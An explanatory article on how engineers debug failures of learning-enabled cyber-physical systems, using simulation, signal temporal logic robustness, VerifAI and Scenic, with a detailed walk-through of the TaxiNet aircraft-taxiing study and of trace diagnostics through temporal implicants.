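# Debugging and Explaining Failures of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Simulation and Formal Specifications

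## What is being debugged, and what counts as an explanation of a failure?

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine, such as a car, aircraft or robot, that software controls in a continuous loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The system is learning-enabled when at least one part of the loop, often a neural network that interprets camera images, gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers run these systems in simulation, write their requirements as formulas, and use a program to check whether each simulated run violates the formulas. Debugging starts with the result of that check and is finished only when somebody knows what to change.

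### The loop and the simulator

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a neural network detects obstacles in the pictures, and a controller sets the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The system is a closed loop because braking changes where the car is when the camera takes its next picture, so the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network outputs the distance directly. If it outputs 30 m when the true distance is 15 m, the controller brakes late, the car gets too close to the obstacle at too high a speed, and every later picture differs from the one the camera would otherwise have taken.

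Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, write the loop as three equations:

$$z = h(\xi, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad \dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env)$$

Here $\xi$ is the state of the machine (for a car: position, heading, steering angle, speed), $env$ is the environment, $z$ is the sensor reading and $u$ is the control action. The function $f$ describes the physics, which determines how fast the state changes. The function $g$ covers everything between the sensor and the brakes, including both the network and the controller. This is enough to study which obstacle mattered, but determining whether the network or the braking logic went wrong requires splitting $g$ in two.

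A simulator computes $h$ and $f$. It takes an environment and a starting state, generates the sensor data, passes them to the perception and control code, moves the simulated car according to the resulting commands, and repeats. This produces a trace, the signals recorded over time. Simulation lets engineers stage events that are too rare or too dangerous to collect on a road, such as accidents. It also gives them the truth about the scene. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying perception systems with simulators, points out that to state that a network detected every pedestrian in an image, we must know where the pedestrians are, and that a program able to read this off the pixels without mistakes would already have solved the original problem. In a simulation, the pedestrians' positions are known because they were set when the scene was created. For the braking car, the true gap is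 available at every instant, along with the network's estimate of it.

Debugging methods usually treat the simulator as a black box, choosing its inputs and reading its outputs without assuming anything about its code. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, mention that some developers want to protect their intellectual property and that some programs are too complex for any tractable formal model. Black-box methods are also convenient because they work with whichever simulator a company already has. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia add that engineers often write simulation models in C, C++ or Simulink, which lack clear formal semantics, and include opaque third-party parts. Their "grey-box" method uses some knowledge of the learned component and treats the rest as a black box.

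### Requirements as formulas

"The car must not get too close" is too vague for a program to check. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a logic for requirements on quantities that vary continuously over time, now standard under the name signal temporal logic, or STL. Its smallest formulas compare a signal with a number, as in gap ≥ 5. "And", "or" and "not" combine these, and temporal operators stretch them over time. "Always" requires a formula to hold at every moment, "eventually" at one moment or more. Either can carry a time window: "eventually within [0, 2]" means at some moment in the next two seconds. (A further operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The logic defines "always" and "eventually" in terms of it.)

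Most of the expressive power comes from nesting the operators. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that must always stay below 6 in absolute value and that, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. An engineer could write the braking requirement in the same form: always, if the gap is below 20 m, then the brakes are on within half a second.

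STL grew out of metric temporal logic (MTL), which has the same timed operators but applies them to statements that are either true or false at each moment. STL adds the numerical comparisons that turn a real-valued signal into such a statement. The difference seldom matters for debugging. *ARCH-COMP 2021* (Ernst, 2021), the report of a tool competition, lists requirements in either logic for the same task.

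A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a trace came to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas therefore proposed evaluating MTL formulas to numbers in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and STL now uses the same idea. The number is called the robustness of the trace, and it is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. A program computes it by starting with the innermost subformulas and working outwards.

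| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| gap ≥ 5 | gap − 5 |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A, in a window | the minimum of A over the window |
| eventually A, in a window | the maximum of A over the window |

Whether a given motion counts as a failure depends on how the requirement is formulated. Suppose a car's gap is sampled once per second, giving 9, 7, 4 and 6 m, and the requirement is that the gap is always at least 5 m. Subtracting 5 from each sample gives 4, 2, −1 and 1. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −1 and the run fails by one metre. If the gap only had to be at least 5 m at some moment, the maximum would apply and the robustness would be 4. An intermediate requirement is that, at every moment, the gap is at least 5 m at some point within the next second. The larger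 of each of the first three values and its successor is then 4, 2 and 1, and the minimum of these is 1, so the car passes. Donzé and colleagues join the samples with straight lines, which reduces the margin to 0.2 m, but the car still passes.

Donzé and colleagues prove two properties of robustness. First, a nonzero robustness always has the right sign, positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. A robustness of zero doesn't settle the verdict, since a car exactly 5 m away satisfies "at least 5 m" and violates "more than 5 m", yet both formulas score 0. Second, if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness $r$, every trace that differs from it by less than $r$ at each moment also satisfies the formula. Applying this to the negated formula covers violations, so any trace whose gap differs by less than a metre from 9, 7, 4 and 6 at each moment also fails.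 If the simulator recorded the gap wrongly by 30 cm, that can't explain the verdict unless the error fed back through the loop earlier.

Robustness has weaknesses as a guide to causes. Minimum and maximum each select a single value, so the −1 above depends only on the third sample, even though the car may already have been braking far too late during the first two. Also, when a requirement combines a distance with a speed, the minimum compares metres with metres per second, so switching the speed to kilometres per hour can change which of two violated conditions appears worse.

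### Finding failing scenes and describing them

Falsification is the search for a run that violates the specification. A search program picks an initial state and inputs, simulates the system, computes the robustness and uses the result to choose the next attempt, aiming for a negative value. Search methods have changed over several generations, but *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still states the problem as an optimisation over initial conditions and input signals. Miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, can also guide the search, according to an overview of black-box safety validation from the Stanford AI Lab. A successful search produces a counterexample, which consists of the failing environment and its trace. An unsuccessful search proves very little. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia write that nobody can expect a proof of correctness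 for systems with black-box parts and strongly non-linear dynamics.

The search should vary semantic features, which are meaningful parameters of the scene such as the other car's position, its colour and the time of day. The simulator then renders the corresponding image. Searching over pixels directly is hopeless because a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ values, a number with more than four million digits, and nearly all of those images show nothing recognisable. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for this kind of analysis, is built on semantic features. They matter at least as much for explanation as for search, because an engineer can understand and act on a condition like "an orange car behind the cones" but not on a list of pixel values. However, if the chosen features leave out glare, no search will vary it and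 no explanation in terms of those features can include it.

Engineers need a way to write down such scenes, including the parts left to chance. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a programming language for the purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and each execution draws one scene from it. Two lines are enough for a start:

```
ego = Car
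Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first line puts the car that carries the camera at a random point on a road, facing along it (both are defaults in the definition of a car). The second puts another car 20 to 40 m ahead and up to 10 m to either side. Programs can also impose constraints and specify how other road users behave over time, such as following a lane and braking when something blocks it. Scenic does no rendering itself, so a small interface connects it to a simulator. Fremont and colleagues used it with the game Grand Theft Auto V, a robotics simulator and a flight simulator, among others. Scenic is still in use. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of language models that write such scripts, pairs it with the driving simulator CARLA and shows four different simulations from one script.

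Writing a scene as a program helps with debugging because an engineer can loosen the description gradually. Starting from the exact failing configuration, the engineer can vary only the colours, then only the positions, and see when the failure goes away. Fremont and colleagues describe a spectrum from "a car at 1.2 m × 4 m" through "a badly-parked car" to "a car on the road", and an engineer can move along it in either direction.

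### Failure and fault

A failure happens during a run, while a fault is a defect in the design (in a component, a model or a requirement) that leads to failures and exists whether or not the machine is running. Fremont and colleagues studied a network that detects cars in images, starting with one image that it misclassified. This was a wrong answer by one component, not a failed run, but the same distinction applies. By varying the scene, they traced the error to a general deficiency in the training set. They replaced part of the training data, and the resulting network also did better on its original test set. Retraining on the one bad image would have addressed that error without correcting the fault in the training data.

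Faults and failures do not correspond one to one. For example, a network can misclassify an obstacle while the car is still far away, classify it correctly a moment later, and cause no harm. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore analyse the braking system once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. They search for the real network's errors only where the car is safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second, because a classification error could matter there. They then test each error they find in the full system to see whether it leads to a violation.

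A crash in *VERIFAI* shows the opposite difficulty, where one failure has more than one candidate fault. A simulated car had to steer around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones. The controller began a lane change when a network's estimate of the distance to the cones fell below 15 m. In one scene the network detected an orange car instead of the cones, so the lane change started too early. The controller completed only part of it, and the car crashed. The misdetection is the obvious candidate, but the controller may also be at fault, because it might have avoided the crash if it had been able to finish or abandon the manoeuvre. The choice between them depends partly on what each component was supposed to do, and the network had no written specification.

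### Why ordinary debugging falls short

A programmer debugs conventional software by tracing a wrong output back through the code to a line that does something it should not. A trained network has no such line, because it runs the same long series of multiplications and additions whether its answer is right or wrong. The parameters used in those operations were set by training, so no single parameter has an intended value to compare it with.

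Conventional debugging also relies on knowing what each part should do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) conclude in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it may be impossible to write a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and does not refer to any learned component. Most later work has taken this approach, rightly it seems, but it makes failures harder to explain, because a violation shows that the car failed without showing which part failed.

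Because the simulator provides the true gap, an engineer can plot the network's error at every instant, but the plot doesn't show how much error is too much. An error of three metres may change nothing at a distance of 60 m but could use up the whole margin at 8 m. The tolerable error depends on the rest of the loop: the speed, the controller and what happens next.

A failure can also appear later than the error that caused it. Elimelech and colleagues describe how an object in the environment affects the outcome: it alters an observation at some moment, the observation alters a decision, and the decision alters the rest of the trajectory. In the traffic-cone crash, the wrong detection came first, then the premature lane change, and finally the collision, in a different part of the loop. By the moment of collision, the network's output may well be correct. Someone who inspects only the last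 half second will find every component responding reasonably, in a car that can no longer avoid the crash.

### Kinds of explanation

In debugging, an explanation of a failure must claim either that the outcome would have been different if some condition had been different, or that certain conditions were enough on their own to produce it. Identifying an event that preceded a crash does not by itself explain it. Rerunning the simulation with a change can test either claim. The test only works if an unchanged run always gives the same result, so Elimelech and colleagues assume that the environment is the only source of variation. Hidden randomness in the simulator would make a change look like a cause when it had no effect.

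Within that requirement, people mean different things when they ask why a run failed. Suppose the braking car ends up 4 m from a parked van at dusk, with a billboard behind the van.

The narrowest explanation identifies which signal in the trace made the formula false, and over what interval. For the four samples above, it is the gap in the third second. This explanation requires only one trace and one formula, with no further simulation, and it locates the violation without identifying its causes.

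Another answer is to look across many runs for conditions that failures have in common. When Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues tested a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, it failed for 38 of 1,000 randomly chosen configurations. An explanation of this kind would describe what distinguishes those 38 from the rest. For the car, the finding might be that most failures happen at dusk. This helps in deciding where to test next or when not to drive, but it describes a pattern across runs, and dusk may have had no part in this particular crash.

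To explain the single crash, one has to intervene in that run by removing the billboard but keeping the dusk, then simulate it again. Elimelech and colleagues distinguish causal models that generalise from many past cases in order to predict from "actual causality", a formal theory of what caused one specific event that has already happened. The two can disagree without either being wrong. If the car stops in time without the billboard, the billboard mattered in this crash, even if billboards are harmless in nearly every other run.

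None of this identifies which part to repair. Seshia and colleagues suggested in 2016 that methods for localising failures could establish whether a learned component was responsible for a violation by the whole system. In the example, this means separating the network's distance estimate from the controller's response to it. That requires signals from inside the loop, which a pure black-box view does not provide.

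Tracing a failure to the network still leaves open what the network does wrong, which an engineer who has to retrain it wants to know. For example, it might place the edge of the van on the billboard whenever the two have similar colours. An explanation at this level describes a pattern of inputs and the network's wrong response to them. This is the level that most directly suggests a change to the training data, but it is also the furthest from the formula used to detect the failure, because the controller, the physics and several seconds of driving come between the network's error and the violation of the formula.

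## How does one debugging session go from a failure to a confirmed cause?

In 2020, researchers from Boeing and the University of California debugged an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. They looked for conditions that the failures had in common, changed the simulation to test one suspected cause, checked which component was at fault, and retrained the network. They also published unfavorable results, including repairs that made things worse. They used VerifAI, the toolkit from the traffic-cone crash example, and what they could learn depended a good deal on how it chooses and records runs.

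### VerifAI and its error table

An engineer gives VerifAI a system that a simulator can run, a description of the environments to try, and a property to check. In the falsification loop, a sampler picks a point in the feature space (one value for each semantic feature). A monitor then scores the resulting trace, usually by the robustness of an MTL formula. VerifAI records each result before the sampler picks the next point.

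The engineer builds the feature space out of ranges and lists of values. In the code for the traffic-cone scene in VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, the car's cruising speed can be between 10 and 20, the broken-down car's colour is three numbers, each with its own range, and each cone has a setting that takes one of five values. The engineer can instead define the space with a Scenic program, which is easier when objects must be positioned in a geometric relation to each other.

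VerifAI now comes with five samplers. Two are passive, meaning they don't use the results of earlier runs. One draws points at random, and the other follows the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a range evenly. Between 0 and 1, the sequence can go ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛, ⅝ and so on, with each new point landing in a gap left by the earlier ones. The other three samplers are active, meaning they use the scores from earlier runs. The cross-entropy sampler, for example, maintains a probability distribution over the feature space and keeps shifting it towards the points that scored badly.

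Active sampling finds failures faster, but it biases the table of recorded runs. If the sampler has shifted towards dusk scenes, most failures in the table will be at dusk, and so will most successful runs.

Dreossi and colleagues designed the error table with one row per counterexample and one column per feature, and gave VerifAI two ways of analysing it. For features whose values have an order, such as a position or a brightness, the toolkit uses principal component analysis. Write the failing rows as vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$. The analysis computes their covariance matrix

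$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

and finds its eigenvectors. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the failures spread out most. Suppose a network misses nearby cars in dark images and distant cars in bright ones. The failures then lie along a diagonal in the plane of distance and brightness, and the first component points along that diagonal. An engineer who examined distance and brightness separately could miss the pattern. Directions make no sense for features without an order, such as the type of car or the background picture, so for those VerifAI reports the values that recur most often among the failures.

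Both analyses are easy to misread because they use only the failures. A background that appears in half of the failures is suspicious only if it appears in far fewer than half of all runs. The example settings in VerifAI's usage guide save only the runs that violated the specification, so an engineer who wants to compare them with the good runs has to turn on saving for those too. Principal components also depend on units, so a distance of up to 2,000 m will dominate a rain fraction between 0 and 1 unless the engineer rescales them.

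Besides helping to explain failures, the table can guide the sampler during the search or supply images for retraining. For retraining, VerifAI can pick failures at random, pick a group of similar ones, or generate new points from the principal components.

The developers still maintain both tools. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a VerifAI release from 8 May 2026 and a Scenic release from the day before. Scenic is now at version 3, which handles three-dimensional shapes and works out which objects block others from view. A newcomer can try the method without a commercial simulator, because VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* includes a braking example that uses a simple built-in simulator. The car must stay at least 5 m from whatever is ahead, and only the distance to the obstacle varies. After five runs, the program prints a table of failures and a table of safe runs, with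 the robustness of each run. Some of the 2019 examples are out of date. For example, the cart-pole controller relies on a library that is incompatible with the current version of another library the toolkit's examples need, so the developers say it can't easily be run currently.

*ScenicProver* (2025) builds on Scenic for a different purpose, to help establish how reliable a system is. It combines proofs about some components with tests of others. On two example systems, it gave a stronger guarantee than Scenic alone for the same amount of testing, under assumptions that its developers consider reasonable. The tutorial's methods for analysing an error table still date from 2019.

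### The taxiing aircraft

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies TaxiNet, a prototype Boeing developed for a research project of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the pictures and computed the aircraft's motion.

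Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a first version of the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they couldn't target conditions they knew the training data barely covered. After running all the experiments and drawing their conclusions, they learned the training parameters, trained their own copy of the network and repeated everything. Fremont and colleagues explain in the full version of the paper that the two rounds agreed qualitatively and that all the published numbers, including the percentages below, come from the second.

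A Scenic program sampled six values for each run. Three set the starting position and heading: up to 2,000 m down the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, and up to 30° away from its direction. The other three were the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the cloud type (one of six) and the amount of rain. Two runs in three had no rain. The rest used clouds that could produce rain and set it between 25% and 100%, because X-Plane didn't seem to render any below about 25%. The team also varied a tyre mark on the runway at first, but dropped it when experiments showed that it made almost no difference.

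Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. An aircraft that starts 8 m away breaks this immediately, so the team used a weaker version for such runs: the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline within 10 s and then stay there until the run ends at 30 s. With $d$ for the distance from the centreline, $\lozenge$ for "eventually" and $\square$ for "always", the formula is

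$$\varphi = \lozenge_{[0,10]}\,\square\,(d \le 1.5)$$

The table in the previous section gives its robustness as a maximum of minimums, which simplifies:

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\ \min_{t \le s \le 30}\bigl(1.5 - d(s)\bigr) = 1.5 - \max_{10 \le s \le 30} d(s)$$

Starting the inner minimum later removes moments from it, which can only raise it, so the best starting time is always the tenth second. The aircraft's position during the first 10 s therefore doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the worst moment after that. A score of −30 means that the aircraft was 31.5 m from the centreline at that moment.

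The team chose starting conditions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. They then simulated more than 4,000 random runs, over 33 hours of taxiing. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely. Failures were so common that the team didn't need a more sophisticated search to find them. Random sampling also helped with the later analysis. The runs followed a known distribution, and this time the table kept the successful runs along with the failures, so the two can be compared directly. For instance, two thirds of all runs were in dry weather, so if two thirds of the failures had also been in dry weather, that would not have suggested that dry weather was a cause.

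### What the plots suggested

The team analyzed this table by plotting the robustness against each parameter and inspecting the plots. With only six parameters, they considered this enough and didn't use VerifAI's clustering or principal component analysis.

In the plot by time of day, almost every late-morning run succeeded, while early-morning runs consistently failed. The team attributed the failures to dim light.

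Robustness plotted against starting position was flat along nearly the whole runway, except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered far off and robustness fell to about −30. The plot didn't explain the drop, so the team checked the airport map and found that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m. Simulation images showed that the centreline and edge markings disappear at the crossing.

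The effect of clouds was harder to interpret. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. Performance under a clear sky also rose and fell irregularly over the day. Averaging the clear and cloudy runs over all hours could have hidden much of this, but the team drew a separate time-of-day curve for each of three cloud types. Plotting pairs of parameters was manageable here because six parameters form only 15 pairs, but 30 would form 435, which is one reason to have a program learn such conditions as rules.

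Some of these explanations have better support than others. The explanation for the crossing is fairly strong, because the drop occurs in a narrow stretch of runway and the pictures show what is missing there. Dim light is a reasonable guess, but Fremont and colleagues report no experiment that changed only the light. The sun is also low in the early morning, which changes other things about the picture. The explanation for the clouds is the only one they tested by intervening.

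### Switching off the shadows

TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway is bright and easy to see then. Too much light couldn't be the explanation, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light is brightest. The team compared pictures from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds. If strong shadows caused the errors, TaxiNet would fail on clear afternoons and do better on cloudy ones, which was the pattern in the plots.

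The shadow was still only a hypothesis, because other things also change after noon, such as the direction of the light. To test it, the team wrote a new Scenic scenario that had no clouds, fixed the aircraft's position and varied only the time of day. They used the Halton sampler to spread the times evenly, so relatively few runs were enough. They ran the scenario once normally and once with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. The robustness fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

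The second set of runs is much better evidence than the plots. The sun still crossed the sky and the light still changed in those runs, so neither can have caused the fluctuations without the shadows. This experiment required a simulator, because removing the shadows on a real airfield means removing the sunlight.

The result has limits, some of which matter for a repair. Switching off shadow rendering removes every shadow in the scene, so the experiment shows only that shadows were responsible. The pictures suggest that it was the aircraft's own shadow, which is a convincing inference on an open runway. The test also used only one position on the runway, and it doesn't show how the shadow affected the network. For example, the network may have classified the shadow's edge as a painted line, or it may simply have given erratic outputs for an unfamiliar kind of picture.

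Some runs failed at favourable times and places, so shadows, dim light and the crossing don't explain every failure. The team traced some of the failures in these runs to an extreme starting angle or a start far from the centreline.

### Clearing the controller

A shadow in the picture can affect the aircraft only through the network, but the controller might also contribute to the failure. It might respond badly to small errors from the network, or steer too slowly to recover from a difficult start. To test this, the team disconnected the network, gave the controller the true offset and heading from the simulator, and repeated the failing runs. The aircraft met the requirement in every repeated run.

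Fremont and colleagues conclude that mispredictions by the network caused all the failures. The test shows that the controller can handle all of these situations, including the steep angles and distant starts, when it has correct information. It doesn't show that the controller tolerates as much error as it should. A controller that averaged the network's estimates over a second or two might have tolerated some of the mispredictions. The network was still the obvious thing to repair in this prototype, because it did so badly in ordinary daylight.

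### A cause that was missing from the table

The VerifAI toolkit drew the samples, passed them to X-Plane, scored the traces and filled in the table. People chose the six parameters and their ranges, decided what to plot, read the plots by eye, looked up the airport map, compared the pictures, thought of the shadow, and designed the experiments that tested the shadow explanation and the controller. The paper presents the whole process as an application of VerifAI and says the toolkit helped identify the root cause of the cloud problem, which suggests a larger role than the toolkit had.

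Analyzing the table could not have identified the shadow, because none of its six parameters recorded one. At best, the analysis could have produced a condition like "clear sky, between 2 and 3 pm". This correctly describes when TaxiNet failed, but an engineer who stopped there might have blamed glare and worked on the camera's exposure. Someone had to look at the pictures and recognize the shadow to get from the time and weather to a more specific explanation.

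For this study, the team extended Scenic so that an outside sampler can set chosen values in a program. Previously, a program's distribution was fixed. They then had the cross-entropy sampler adjust the distribution of scenes to find failures by one of the retrained networks. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had moved about 79% of the probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% to the first 200 m, with almost nothing left for the rest of the runway. These intervals match where the network performed worst in the plots, and the sampler found them without anyone having to read a plot. However, the output is only a list of intervals, so someone still has to look at the map to learn that a second runway crosses there.

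The team planned to automate more of the error analysis in later work, starting from clustering.

### Retraining the network

The team trained three new networks from scratch. Each used the same training settings and the same number of training and validation images as the original, so that differences in performance would come from the choice of images.

| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
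|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread scenes from the test scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

By far the largest improvement, from 55% to 82%, required no diagnosis. The generic network was trained on scenes from the same Scenic program that had generated the test runs, covering every hour, cloud type and position. After this retraining, performance no longer depended on time of day or clouds. The shadow experiment explained a failure, but the generic retraining would have had the same result without it, and the team did not have to collect images with shadows deliberately. The comparison also slightly favors the new networks, because their training scenes and test runs came from the same distribution,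 which may not have been true of the original network.

Several differences in the table are too small to interpret. With about 4,000 runs per network, the sampling error on a difference between 82% and 83% is almost a percentage point, and 0.6% and 0.5% correspond to about 24 and 20 runs. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be sampling error, but it compares only two trained networks, and training the same network twice can also give different results.

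The crossing remained a problem for the generic and Halton networks, and here the team did use the diagnosis to guide the repair. For the specialised network, they raised the share of training scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 m, where the network also had trouble, from 20% to 35%. Performance near the crossing improved a lot, and the aircraft now rarely left the runway. However, it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, which violates the requirement.

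However, the specialised network did worse than both of the others over the rest of the runway. Because the size of the training set was fixed, the extra scenes had displaced others, and the share of scenes from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 m fell from 40% to 10%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might be necessary. They also say that a failure rate of 14% is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, and they had tested, debugged and retrained it only once.

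The team also tried adding images to the existing set without removing any. They took the generic network, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and continued training for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were more ordinary scenes, stayed at 82% when they came from the failure distribution that the cross-entropy sampler had learned, and fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing. Fremont and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and don't explain the drop. The crossing was a real weakness of the network, and the added images showed it, so a correct diagnosis evidently doesn't determine how much of the training data should reflect it.

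## Which part of the run violated the specification, and is the specification right?

The requirement for the taxiing aircraft involved one distance, so a plot of that distance showed when a run violated it. Most requirements combine several signals with deadlines, so finding which part of the trace made the formula false takes some work. Finding that part is a sensible first step after any failure because it needs no new simulation, and quite often it leads an engineer to suspect the requirement rather than the machine.

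### The values that already imply a violation

Take this requirement for the braking car: whenever the gap is under 10 m, the speed falls under 5 m/s within 2 s. As a formula,

$$\square\,\bigl(gap < 10 \;\rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,2]}\,(speed < 5)\bigr)$$

A run gives the following six samples. The last row is the robustness of the part in brackets at each second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
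|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Speed (m/s) | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Robustness | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The gap is under 10 m at seconds 2 and 3, and each starts a two-second deadline. The car misses the first deadline because it is still moving at 7 m/s at second 4, but it meets the second because its speed is 4 m/s at second 5.

The violation therefore depends on four of the twelve numbers: the gap at second 2 and the speeds at seconds 2, 3 and 4. As long as that gap is under 10 m and those three speeds are at least 5 m/s, the formula is false whatever the other eight numbers are. All four are needed to establish the violation. If we did not know the speed at second 3, for instance, the car might have slowed to 4 m/s then and met its deadline.

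Logicians call a set of basic facts that is enough to settle a formula an implicant, and a prime implicant if no fact in it is superfluous. Ferrère, Maler and Ničković (2015), in *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants*, carried the idea over to formulas about time. A program can find such a set by working inwards from the whole formula, with rules that follow from the meaning of the operators:

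| To explain why this is false | Collect an explanation for |
|---|---|
| A and B | one part that is false |
| A or B | both parts |
| not A | why A is true |
| always A | one moment at which A is false |
| eventually A | every moment in the window |

In the example, the program can pick only second 2 to explain the failed "always". "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so explaining its failure requires showing both that the gap was under 10 m and that the speed did not fall in time. The second condition is a failed "eventually", so the explanation includes all three speeds.

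The rules for "and" and "always" leave a choice, so a failure can have several minimal explanations. If the speed at second 5 had been 6 m/s instead of 4, the car would also have missed the second deadline, and the gap at second 3 with the speeds at seconds 3 to 5 would explain the failure just as well as the first four values. Careless choices can also make an explanation larger than necessary. For example, the formula "(near and dark) or (near and wet)" fails when "near", "dark" and "wet" are all false. Explaining the first half by "not dark" and the second by "not near" uses two facts, although "not near" is enough to explain both.

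### What robustness picks out instead

The robustness of the run is −1, the minimum of the last row. Tracing the minimums and maximums back shows that this value comes from the gap at second 2, which is 9 and which the formula compares with 10. At second 2 the "or" takes the larger of two values, −1 from the gap and −2 from the lowest speed in the window (7 against a limit of 5), so the result comes from the gap rather than the speed.

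The implicant is the set of values that together make the formula false. Robustness finds the single value closest to reversing the verdict and measures how far it would have to change. Here, one more metre of gap at second 2 would have meant there was no deadline to miss. The requirement doesn't forbid a gap of 9 m, but it does impose a duty on the car when the gap is that small, and the car failed in that duty through its speed. An engineer could easily misread the robustness result as meaning that the gap itself was a metre too small.

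The choice of units matters here too. If the gap is measured in decimetres, its contribution at second 2 becomes −10. The −2 from the speed is then the larger value, so the robustness comes from the speed at second 4. The implicant contains the same four values in either unit, because it depends only on whether each condition holds.

Neither answer identifies a faulty component. The car may have been too fast because the network overestimated the gap, because the controller braked too gently on a correct estimate, because the brakes were weak, or because another driver cut in and left too little time. Any of these causes could produce the same four values. The formula refers only to the true gap and the true speed, so a diagnosis of it cannot include any other signal. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019) make this objection to trace diagnostics in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS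 Models*, describing it as explaining a failure only at the model's input and output interface. A formula about the network's estimate or the brake command would bring those signals into the explanation, but someone would then have to decide what each component must guarantee to the rest of the system.

An implicant is also a claim about the formula and the recorded numbers, not about how the car behaves. We can lower the speed at second 4 in the recording and leave every other value alone, but braking harder in the simulator would also change the later gaps.

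### Following violations over a whole run

Robustness is a single minimum, so when a run breaks the requirement more than once, it reflects only the worst violation. In the changed trace, with 6 m/s at second 5, the car misses two deadlines, but the robustness is still −1.

The same thing happens in online monitoring, where a program checks the trace while the system is running. The classic monitor computes the range of robustness values that the run could still end with. Once the upper end of this range is negative, the violation is certain, and the upper end can never rise. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The vehicle exceeds the limit at time 20, is 5 over at time 30, drops back below the limit at time 35, and exceeds it again from 40 to 45. The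 classic monitor's reading falls to −5 at time 30 and stays there, so it shows neither the recovery nor the second period of speeding.

Their alternative starts from the violation epoch, a set of pairs that each combine a basic condition with a moment. The rules for collecting these pairs resemble those for implicants, except that the epoch includes every false part of an "and" and every bad moment of an "always", while an implicant needs only one. In the changed trace, the epoch contains the gaps at seconds 2 and 3 and the speeds at seconds 2 to 5. A minimal implicant is shorter, but if an engineer repairs only what it lists, the run may still fail.

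In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car must decelerate within 5 time units whenever its speed is above 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20, and the car doesn't start to decelerate until time 30. The epoch contains the speed from time 20 to 25 and the acceleration from time 20 to 30. It doesn't contain the speed after time 25, because the car decelerated within 5 time units of those later moments.

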